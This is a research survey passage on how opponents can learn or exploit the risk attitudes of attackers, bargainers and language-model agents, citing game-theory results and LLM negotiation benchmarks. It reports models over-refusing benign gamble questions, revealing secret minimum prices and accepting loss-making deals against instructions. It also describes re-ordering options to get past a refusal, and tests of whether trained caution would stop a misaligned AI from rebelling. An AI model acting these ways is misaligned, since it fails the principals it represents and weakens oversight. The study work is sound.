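Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any other attacker can always do best by getting the defender to play its maximin strategy, the patrol with the highest payoff against the most damaging possible attack. The defender could have computed that patrol without learning anything about the attacker.

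The theorem is about payoffs, but it also covers risk aversion, because an attacker with square-root utility behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one that values A at √10 and B at 2. In the original two-target example, the maximin strategy is the 0.71 patrol. If the square-root attacker reveals its risk aversion, it faces the 0.61 patrol and gains 2.45 on average. If it pretends to be risk-neutral, it faces the 0.71 patrol, attacks B and gains 2.86 on average, which eliminates the defender's benefit from exploiting its risk aversion. A risk-averse client benefits in the same way from appearing risk-neutral to an insurer.

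The defender can discourage this imitation by deviating slightly from the apparent best response. Suppose it guards A 70% of the time, instead of 71%, whenever the attacker appears to be risk-neutral. A truly risk-neutral attacker will now choose A, so an imitator must do the same. The square-root attacker values a 30% chance of 10 less than the 61% chance of 4 it would get by revealing its true preferences, so it no longer gains by imitating. The defender's average loss against attackers who really are risk-neutral rises from 2.86 to 3.00.

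Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy of this kind when the defender has a finite list of possible attackers. In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The reduction was large when the list always included an attacker whose gains were the defender's losses. In those games, the best policy sometimes gave the defender nearly as much as it would have had against an honest attacker. In the two-target example, the attacker whose gains are the defender's losses is a risk-neutral one, which any realistic list would include.

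These results assume that the attacker always acts with the same risk attitude. A risk-neutral attacker could pretend to be risk-averse and then stop. Each decoy attack on B under the 0.61 patrol earns it 0.41 less than it would get under the 0.71 patrol, while one surprise attack on A earns 1.02 more. A single surprise attack therefore more than offsets the loss from two decoys, and the attacker gains more if the defender is slow to notice the change.

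Deception does not always hurt the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation more than it does. The leader therefore commits to cooperating, and each side gets a payoff of −1 instead of −2. The paper also shows that in other games, a leader who ignores deception can lose almost all the payoff it could have had.

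### Defenders that fear the worst loss

An attacker can also exploit a defender's caution. If the defender guards A 90% of the time to reduce the risk of losing 10, a risk-neutral attacker chooses B and gains 3.60 on average. If the defender always guards A, the attacker gains 4 every time.

Risk aversion alone does not lead to this mistake. A risk-averse defender who is sure the attacker will respond to the odds can cover A slightly more than 10/14 of the time. The attacker then chooses B, which removes any danger of losing 10 and keeps the average loss at about 2.86.

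Problems arise when the defender is unsure how attackers will respond. Suppose it believes that one attacker in five will attack A regardless of the patrol, while the other four will respond to it. A risk-neutral defender still chooses the 0.71 patrol. Once A is covered well enough to send the other four to B, a patrol at A protects a target worth 10 with probability 0.2, for an average of 2, while a patrol at B protects a target worth 4 with probability 0.8, for an average of 3.2.

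A CARA defender with α = 0.2 (equivalent to 0.01 per dollar if each unit is worth $20) finds a loss of 10 about 5.2 times as bad as a loss of 4, although it is only 2.5 times as large. The defender therefore keeps the patrol at A permanently. This raises its average loss from 2.86 to 3.20, and attackers who respond to the patrol take 4 each.

If that defender is protecting its own property, it may accept the extra 0.34 to avoid ever losing 10, but a risk-neutral principal would not. An attacker could also create the defender's fear by wasting one attack in five on the fully guarded A. If it takes B the rest of the time, it averages 3.20, still more than the 2.86 it would get from a risk-neutral defender.

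Researchers have built several models of risk-averse defenders. *Algorithms for a risk-averse Stackelberg game with multiple adversaries* calls risk aversion reasonable when the stakes are high. Its defender uses a CARA-style risk measure against attackers who follow quantal response, meaning they choose better targets more often but not always. *Location and Strategies in Stackelberg Security Games with Risk Aversion* adds other forms of caution, such as limiting the probability of a large loss. Both papers focus on computing the defender's best patrol, not on how much an attacker could gain by anticipating it.

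A defender can also misplace its protection because it misjudges probabilities. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) studies how such defenders divide a security budget among the steps an intruder must take. In one example, the best plan spends the whole budget on the bottlenecks that every route to the target must cross. A defender who misjudges probabilities spends some of it elsewhere and suffers a higher true expected loss. An attacker would see poorly placed protection whether the defender was misjudging probabilities or risk-averse, but correcting the probabilities would fix the problem only for the first kind of defender.

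### Learning agents and language models

There is little evidence on whether anyone can exploit risk-averse AI agents in security games. Recent work on learning agents studies manipulation through weaknesses other than risk aversion. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers a follower whose standard learning algorithm favours actions that might turn out to be better than they have so far appeared. A deceptive leader first rewards one action to raise the follower's estimate of it, then switches to a strategy that makes another action better for the follower. The leader exploits the follower's optimism, which is closer to the opposite of caution.

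*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) reverses the roles, with a follower that knows how the leader learns and distorts what the leader observes. It derives limits on how well any learning rule in a broad class can do against such a follower. It also gives an example where the manipulation helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in the leader's estimates.

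The work with language models bears less directly on whether risk aversion can be exploited. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) presents a framework in which a leader and a follower reason through prompts, and applies it to spearphishing, which targets a particular person with deceptive messages. In *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields. The contest resembles a security game, but the models' weaker performance doesn't show that they are risk-averse.

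An experimenter could run a simple, direct test by offering a language-model attacker the two-target game at several levels of coverage and recording where it switches from A to B. A switch near 0.71 would indicate risk neutrality, and a switch near 0.61 would indicate square-root utility. The experimenter would also need to offer the same gambles without a defender or a crime, because a model might avoid A for reasons unrelated to risk, such as reluctance to carry out the more damaging attack.

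## How an opponent learns an agent's attitude to risk, and how it can be hidden

An attacker who switches targets at a particular level of coverage gives away its attitude to risk. Any choice between a gamble and a sure sum does the same. If a CARA agent takes $38 in place of a half-chance of $100 but refuses $37, its certainty equivalent lies between those two sums. Solving

−(1/α) × ln(½ + ½e^(−100α)) = price

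gives α ≈ 0.0100 for a price of $38 and α ≈ 0.0109 for $37, so the agent's α is between about 0.010 and 0.011.

A buyer who knows only that the lowest price the seller will accept is between $0 and $50 can halve the range with each offer, and six offers narrow it to less than $1. The buyer loses no money when an offer is refused, and on average it makes money on every sale below $50.

### One price fits several agents

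The gamble has to be large enough for risk aversion to matter. Many researchers use a ten-question test by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. In question 1, option A pays $2.00 with a 10% chance and $1.60 otherwise, while option B pays $3.85 with a 10% chance and $0.10 otherwise. The chance of the higher prize rises by ten percentage points with each question. A risk-neutral agent chooses A four times and then switches to B. An agent with square-root utility that counts only its winnings chooses A six times. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 chooses A four times, like the risk-neutral agent, although it would sell a 50% chance of $100 for $38.

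A single price also fits more than one kind of agent. All three agents below would sell that half-chance for $38, but they value other gambles differently:

| Agent | Half-chance of $100 | Half-chance of $1,000 | $100 or $50, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $38 | $69 | $72 |
| Power utility, g = 0.716 | $38 | $380 | $74 |
| Dual theory, treating ½ as 0.38 | $38 | $380 | $69 |

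A buyer who mistakes the CARA agent for one with power utility will overpay by $311 for the 50% chance of $1,000. The last column distinguishes the agents with curved utility functions from the one that distorts probabilities. This difference matters if the buyer later bargains with the agent over a fixed sum.

### Copies, published rules and private instructions

Real agents do not always answer consistently, but an opponent can reduce the error by asking several copies the same question. If each copy gives the wrong answer one time in five, the majority answer from nine copies will be wrong only about 2% of the time. A human negotiator would notice the repetition, but separate instances of a language model share no memory unless someone connects them.

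An opponent may not need to ask about an agent's attitude to risk if the developer publishes how the model should behave. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote "constitutions", short first-person descriptions of a model's character that include its utility function, with α = 0.01 per dollar. They then trained Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if the constitution were always in their prompt.

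The trained model's attitude to risk can still differ from the published number. Both Gemma models came close to matching a copy that had the constitution in its prompt, while the Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues tested gambles close to the point of indifference, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. An opponent who trusted the constitution and offered such a model $38 for the coin toss might have been able to buy it for less.

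Private instructions are a bigger obstacle, because an opponent can question the public version of a model, but the copy it bargains with may have a prompt from its principal that the opponent cannot see. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such prompts shift risk aversion. It gave ten models the Holt-Laury questions, with 35 trials for each prompt. One prompt told the model to be "a highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual", and another told it to be an adventurous individual who loves risk.

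Most models changed their choices substantially between the two prompts. Llama 3.1 8B barely reacted, and DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when told to be cautious. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were mostly risk-neutral and responded little to other changes of context, such as the gender of the person they were playing. These questions involved less than $4, so the models could still be considerably risk-averse over larger sums.

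Training may make a model cautious in a way that prompts cannot fully remove. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion, and that this caution persisted despite prompts. This is compatible with prompts shifting most models' attitudes to risk, if the more heavily trained models remain more cautious than the rest. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training changes a model's risk preferences more stably than prompts or worked examples do.

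### Measurements on recent models

The most detailed measurements come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an abstract currency, and a sure amount that rose in steps of one token. A model that prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens but accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on this scale.

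OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that value over successive generations. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly treat such questions as arithmetic, working out the average payoffs and choosing the larger one. Older models usually worked out the averages correctly too, but more often let the details of the situation override them.

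In a separate test, the researchers offered gambles in dollars that paid either half or one and a half times the average payoff, with equal probability. The table compares the results. The discount is how far the model's certainty equivalent fell below the average payoff.

| Model | Tokens, deciding for itself | Tokens, deciding for a person | Discount, $10 average | Discount, $10 million average |
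|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | Under 4% either way | Under 4% either way |

An opponent who assumed constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would badly misjudge Opus 5. A discount of 50 cents on the $10 gamble implies an α of about 0.04. A CARA agent with that α would sell equal chances of $5 million and $15 million for only $17 more than $5 million, whereas Opus 5's selling price was about $8.5 million, a discount of about 15%. Power utility fits better but not perfectly. A 5% discount implies a g of about 0.6 at any stakes, and no g between 0 and 1 gives a discount above 13.4% on these gambles.

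The opponent also has to ask how the agent would choose for the person it represents. Opus 5 was clearly more cautious when deciding for a human than for itself, and so was Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose value fell from 9.60 to 7.76. An agent bargaining for a human may therefore be easier to exploit than its answers about its own tokens suggest. A value of 7.98 corresponds to power utility with g of roughly 0.75. Nash's solution would give a player with that utility about $43 of $100 against a risk-neutral opponent. No one has tested whether Opus 5 would settle for this.

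Most of the frontier models switched from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within a single step, so a few questions can locate the switch. When the researchers repeated the same question, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (The paper's text mistakenly calls Opus 5 the most stable.) Repeating the question can average out this noise, but presentation had a larger effect, moving Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

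Opus 5's behaviour changed further in realistic situations. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen scenarios, while most other models stayed close to risk-neutral. In one scenario, a model could choose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the sure 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If this explanation is accurate, the choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because a model that does not want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. If an opponent inferred a high α from this choice and offered a low price for a gamble over money, Opus 5 could refuse.

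### Does an attitude carry over to other settings?

Some evidence suggests that a model's caution relative to other models is stable. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models on drone navigation, medical triage and investment. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. Five of the models kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in navigation and the most cautious in the other two. Rong, Huang and Du (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that models had stable poker styles, which ranged from conservative to aggressive and depended little on their opponents. A rival could thus learn something about a model's attitude to risk by watching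 it play. But knowing that one model is more cautious than another does not tell a buyer what price to offer.

What looks like caution can also be a misunderstanding of the rules. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had three models act as sellers in 60 rounds of second-price auctions, with 40 agents per model. In each round, an agent set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it would sell. Average reserve prices were 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people. Telling the models to be risk-averse hardly changed their reserve prices, while telling them to be risk-seeking raised those prices.

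The models therefore seem risk-averse by default, since a lower reserve price makes a sale more likely. But risk aversion cannot explain how their prices varied with the number of bidders. Raising the reserve price slightly matters only if all but one of the bids are below it, and the seller then faces the same trade-off as with a single bidder. The best reserve price for any expected-utility seller is therefore the same for one bidder as for ten. GPT-4o set an average of 2 with one bidder and 20 or more with at least four. With one bidder and the lower of the experiment's two value distributions, a risk-neutral seller would set 42 and a seller with square-root utility about 22. A price of 2 would require g ≈ 0.12, so GPT-4o more probably did not understand that a lone bidder pays only the reserve price.

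The agents' consistency would help an opponent whatever its cause. Feng and colleagues gave the 40 agents different ages, genders and fields of study, yet their prices varied much less than people's. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the price sequences from different runs had correlations above 0.99.

Risk aversion that developers deliberately train into a model may carry over less reliably from small stakes to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They wanted to know whether it would stay cautious at stakes high enough to tempt a misaligned AI to rebel. In the test, the model chose between a "Cooperate" option with a higher chance of a moderate payoff and a riskier option with a lower chance of a far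 larger one. The stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude.

| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

A CARA agent with the target α would choose "Cooperate" every time. An opponent who relied on the best of these models to be cautious at enormous stakes would be wrong about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet reliable enough to serve as a safeguard. They found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models.

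### Appearing bolder

An agent that knows its choices reveal its attitude to risk can choose differently to hide it. In Nash's bargaining solution, a player with square-root utility who divides $100 with a risk-neutral opponent receives $33.33, but receives $50 if it passes as risk-neutral. Osborne credits Kurz, Thomson and Sobel with showing that, when agreements carry no risk, players in models of this kind gain by pretending to be less risk-averse than they are.

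Repeated dealing also makes it worthwhile to pretend to be less risk-averse when selling a gamble. Suppose a CARA seller with α = 0.01 has a 50% chance of $100 to sell today and another tomorrow. If it accepts $38 today, the buyer will offer $38 tomorrow. If it refuses, the buyer will conclude that α is 0.005 and offer $44. Refusing costs the seller one cent today and gains it $6 tomorrow. Because a seller with α = 0.005 would also refuse $38, the buyer learns nothing from the refusal, and its search for the seller's price no longer works.

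When one copy of an AI agent refuses an offer, a different copy may get the benefit. A copy that considers only its own sale will accept $38 and reveal the price all the others would take. A principal can prevent this by giving every copy the same minimum price.

Pretending to be risk-neutral becomes expensive if the opponent tests it. In the earlier haggling example, where the player demands $60 and is offered $40, the square-root player tolerated a breakdown risk of only 18%, compared with 33% for a risk-neutral one. If the risk is 25%, the square-root player can keep up the pretence only by holding out for $60, a gamble it values at $33.75, instead of taking a sure $40.

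An agent can also hide its attitude to risk by refusing to answer, though an opponent may get around this by asking the question differently. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions, apparently because of a safety filter and not as a bargaining tactic, that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. On the question about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first but only 1% when the sure option did, so an opponent could have obtained an answer by putting the sure option first.

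### Appearing more cautious

In Osborne's model, a player may prefer to seem more risk-averse than it is. Two players must agree on how to divide a flow of output before production can start, so delay reduces the total they can share. In the simplest version, each has made a fixed demand for more than half and can only hold out or accept the other's demand.

Suppose an immediate agreement is worth $100 in total and each player demands two thirds. A player who concedes at once gets $33.33. A player who waits may get two thirds of a smaller total if the other concedes first. In the equilibrium, each player concedes at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer.

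A more cautious player needs better odds to keep waiting. With power utility, the opponent's rate of concession has to be proportional to g/(2^g − 1), which is 1 for a risk-neutral player and about 1.21 for one with square-root utility. An opponent who believes it faces a square-root player therefore concedes 21% faster. A risk-neutral player who creates that belief can hold out to the end and expect $36.46, compared with $33.33 if the opponent knew it was risk-neutral. A square-root player gains nothing by seeming risk-neutral, because the opponent then concedes too slowly for waiting to be worthwhile.

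Osborne also let players choose between two opening demands. If both demands are for more than half, no equilibrium has the more cautious players making one demand and the bolder players making the other, because the bolder players would copy the cautious ones. An opening demand therefore cannot fully reveal a player's attitude to risk. These results require each side to time its concessions so that the other is exactly indifferent. People and language models may not do this, so pretending to be cautious is riskier in practice than the model implies.

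### When both attitudes are private

Two players may not want to reveal their attitudes to risk. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) gives the example of a dollar that must go entirely to one player. If the two fail to agree, each gets 25 cents. They can agree on a lottery for the dollar, but the loser then gets nothing instead of 25 cents.

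If both attitudes are known, the more cautious player gets the better odds, just as it got more lottery tickets when it had a sure $20 to fall back on. Each player's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for the dollar. A risk-neutral player values disagreement at 0.25, while one with power utility and g = 0.6 values it at about 0.44. Nash's solution therefore gives the cautious player a 59% chance of the dollar.

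Suppose that each player's attitude to risk is private, but both know that each prefers a fair coin toss to disagreement, despite any risk aversion. They could use a mechanism, a rule that chooses the outcome based on the attitudes they report. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement here, because both players would rather toss the coin. van Damme and Lang prove that any mechanism that is efficient and treats the players symmetrically must give each an even chance, whatever their attitudes.

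The reason is easiest to see when one player's attitude to risk carries no information about the other's. If the mechanism always reaches agreement, every player wants the highest chance of winning the dollar. If claiming to be cautious raised that chance, everyone would do so, so players will report honestly only if their reports don't affect the odds.

The mechanism cannot reliably check one report against the other, even if the attitudes are correlated. The two chances always add up to one, so reporting is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player can guarantee itself a certain average chance whatever the other does, and the two guarantees add up to one. A player who expected less than its guarantee would change its report. Neither can average more, since the other would then get less than its own guarantee. Each player therefore expects the same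 chance whatever its attitude to risk.

A mechanism can respond to attitudes to risk only if it sometimes lets the talks fail. Suppose it offers one player a choice between a fair coin toss for the dollar and a riskier procedure, which has a 10% chance of breakdown but otherwise gives that player a 52% chance of the dollar. A risk-neutral player values the coin toss at 0.5 and the riskier procedure at 0.493, so it chooses the coin toss. A player with g = 0.6 also values the coin toss at 0.5, but it minds a breakdown less and chooses the riskier procedure, which it values at 0.512. Their choices reveal their different attitudes, but each breakdown leaves the players with 50 cents between them instead of a dollar.

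The theorem covers only disputes in which both sides know how much each values every possible agreement, and only the value of disagreement is private. It applies to the indivisible dollar, but not to dividing $100 when each player's utility for money is unknown. With three or more players whose attitudes are correlated, an efficient mechanism can sometimes respond to private information.

Where the theorem applies, two agents can agree to toss a coin without disclosing anything about their attitudes to risk. Publishing α would remove this privacy, and who gains would depend on the deal. In the dollar example, the cautious agent would gain, because known caution raises its chance from 50% to 59%. When the agents divide a known sum and a breakdown leaves both with nothing, the cautious agent's opponent would gain instead.

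## Language models that concede to secure a deal

In several experiments, language models have settled for less than they could have got, and researchers have sometimes attributed this to risk aversion. An opponent can gain from such concessions without knowing their cause, but knowing it helps the opponent choose a tactic. A risk-averse agent will accept worse terms to avoid a breakdown, so a threat to walk away should work on it. Friendliness may work better on a model that is merely agreeable, and a confusing offer may work better on one that is bad at arithmetic.

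### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, every player has a private value between 10 cents and $1, so a player who values blue chips at 20 cents can profitably sell them to one who values them at 90 cents.

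The three players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each gets three turns. The other two decide simultaneously whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. If neither accepts, the proposer loses only the turn. At the end, each player receives the increase in the value of their chips.

The experimenters recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours for real money. They then replayed the games from the same starting positions with groups consisting only of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents. Both language models date from May 2024. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to the other players' values, updated those probabilities after each acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. They were therefore risk-neutral by design.

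The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible. The last two columns give the proposer's average gain from trades in the three-colour game, or what the proposer would have gained if someone had accepted.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Accepted proposals | Refused proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | $1.83 |
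| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | $0.53 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | $3.39 |

The Bayesian agents asked for the most and earned the most, although their lead over people in the two-colour game was not statistically significant. Qian and colleagues give no rejection rates, but they report that the Bayesian agents' proposals often failed, people's failed less often, and language models usually accepted proposals from other copies of the same model. People typically asked for about as many chips as they offered, while in accepted trades GPT-4o gave an average of 1.77 chips for every chip it received.

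GPT-4o groups still earned as much as groups of people, because whatever a proposer gave up went to another player in the group. When everyone is equally generous, the concessions roughly even out. An opponent that accepted GPT-4o's generous offers and made none in return should come out ahead. Qian and colleagues warn of this danger but did not test it by mixing different kinds of player in one group.

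### Is GPT-4o too generous to be merely cautious?

Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the models' negotiating style: training on cooperative conversations, a tendency to respond passively and avoid risk, and a learned bias against unequal outcomes. A calculation gives a rough check on the second cause.

Suppose a player values blue chips at 20 cents and wants to sell some for green ones, and the other two players will accept any price below their own value. A risk-neutral seller considering only this offer would ask about 65 cents per chip and have a 62% chance of a sale. A seller with square-root utility, also considering only this offer, would ask about 54 cents and have a 76% chance. Risk aversion therefore leads to smaller gains and fewer refusals.

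But GPT-4o gained only about a seventh as much from its accepted proposals as the Bayesian agents did. The seller in this example would have to ask only 26 cents to gain that little per chip, which implies power utility with g of about 0.03. An agent that cautious would sell a 50% chance of $100 for a tiny fraction of a cent. GPT-4o may instead have traded fewer chips at a time, but risk aversion doesn't explain that either, because offering fewer chips at the same price makes a sale no more likely, as long as the other side has enough chips to pay.

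Some of the proposals lost money with no risk involved. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of about 30 cents on each of its proposals that another player accepted, although its prompt told it to propose only trades with positive value. Risk aversion cannot make a certain loss attractive. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the game's interface showed people how each proposal would change the value of their chips, while the models had to work this out themselves when proposing.

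Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90% of the models' proposals swapped one chip for one chip of another colour, for almost no gain. The paper calls this behaviour risk-averse, but swapping ten chips for ten would have earned both sides ten times as much.

### Selling a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found even larger concessions in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, the seller could accept no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The experimenters had each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiate against itself 100 times, and compared the models with people from an earlier experiment.

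| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

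Shah and colleagues describe the anchor as a bargainer's opening offer, but they estimate it by fitting a curve to all of that bargainer's offers. It is better read as the price around which the offers centred, because the other reading would mean that human buyers opened above human sellers, which is unlikely. A bargainer with a rigidity near 1 makes its concessions in a short burst and otherwise holds firm, while one with a rigidity near 0 concedes steadily throughout.

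People settled in the middle, at $230,000. The models' prices all favoured the buyer, and two models settled at the seller's minimum. The model buyers conceded more steadily than people did, yet they got better prices because the model sellers asked for so little. Sellers run by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. When the experimenters allowed only numerical offers, no model's median price changed by more than $500, so persuasive language was not the main cause of the low prices.

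Risk aversion is a poor explanation for these prices. A seller with a minimum of $225,000 gains nothing by selling at $225,000, so it risks nothing by asking for more. Each model also played both sides, so a model that was cautious as a seller should have been equally cautious as a buyer. Nash's solution would then put the price at $230,000, however cautious the model was.

### Measuring exploitability

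Negotiations between copies of the same model don't show how much a different opponent could gain. The 2026 workshop paper *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tested this directly in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. The researchers chose games whose equilibria they could calculate exactly, then compared the models' results with those equilibria. They also tested the models against rational and adversarial opponents.

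The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to pressure and to anchoring, in which an opponent's opening figure pulls later offers towards it. They often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. These results are evidence of exploitability in the technical sense, but many kinds of error could produce them. A risk-averse agent that reasoned correctly would ignore an opening figure that conveys no information, because such a figure changes neither the payoffs nor the odds.

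### Newer models

Models released up to spring 2026 still get less money than they could in negotiations, though they make fewer obvious mistakes. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in price negotiations against simulated opponents. Each opponent had a hidden price limit, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Each model played 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price was acceptable to both sides.

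Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and these 12 models captured between 52% and 69% of the range between the two sides' limits. GPT-5.5 achieved 67% of the result of a benchmark policy calculated with full knowledge of the opponents' behavior, and the best model achieved 77%. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the possible deals and captured 19% of the range, so not all of its failures come from eagerness to agree.

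Qwen3.6-Plus was the only model that made a deal when no profitable one existed, and it did so in just 0.17% of cases. A model that accepted any terms to reach agreement would have done so much more often.

The opponents' messages affected the models even though they did not affect the opponents' prices. Some opponents sent messages that reflected their true stance, while others revealed little about it. All 13 models captured less from the more informative opponents, by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much. This gap shrank for all 11 models they retested with real product prices as a reference point.

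Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with all the normally hidden information about the opponent. Opus 4.7 then did at least as well as the benchmark, so it does not give money away when it knows how much it can get. Giving it the correct probabilities instead closed only 1% of the gap. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even with full information.

Opus 4.7's result is what we would expect from a risk-averse model, but uncertainty also reduces a risk-neutral model's earnings. A risk-neutral seller facing a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 will ask for $50 and earn $25 on average. If it knows the limit, it can ask for that amount and earn $50 on average.

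Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the newest of which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller agreed on the size and price of an order. Each round of delay made a deal less valuable, and both sides knew how much the other would lose. When each model played against itself, the models did not rush to close a deal. They took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the strongest models took 3.25.

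Delay affected the split less than theory predicts. When each round of delay reduced a deal's value to 40% of its previous level for the buyer and 90% for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the gain was about 13%, but the models gave the buyer 40%. With the percentages swapped, the buyer got 71% instead of the predicted 91%.

A preference for splits that look fair fits the results better than risk aversion on both sides, which would not produce this shift towards an even split. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers game with the first pair of delay costs, the buyer gets 11% on average if both players are risk-neutral and only 13% if both have square-root utility.

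### Agreeableness, arithmetic and instructions

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which may make the models agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views even when they are wrong, if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that a baseline model's internal activity resembled conflict avoidance more than approval-seeking. A model trained to avoid conflict might avoid refusing offers even when no money is at risk, and could then look risk-averse to an opponent that saw only its concessions.

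Liang and Xu doubt that one training effect explains their results. When models played against themselves, buyers received on average 70% of the gain with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. A common habit of agreeing should have pushed all three in the same direction. But developers may train agreeableness differently, and some models may treat the buyer as a customer to please.

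Weak arithmetic explains many of the worst deals. Liang and Xu instructed the agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's still ended in a loss-making deal for at least one side. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.6% for the middle tier of models and zero for the strongest tier.

In 109 of 138 such errors, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Risk aversion would have had the opposite effect, because that revenue depended on uncertain demand and a risk-averse buyer would have insisted on paying less than it expected to earn.

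A failure to follow instructions could produce the same deals. An agent may calculate correctly that a contract loses money and still accept it, or may reveal its minimum price after being told to keep it secret. Liang and Xu point out that the cause makes no practical difference to a principal, who can block loss-making contracts with an automatic check either way. But the check would not stop an agent from accepting $226,000 for a house it could have sold for $230,000.

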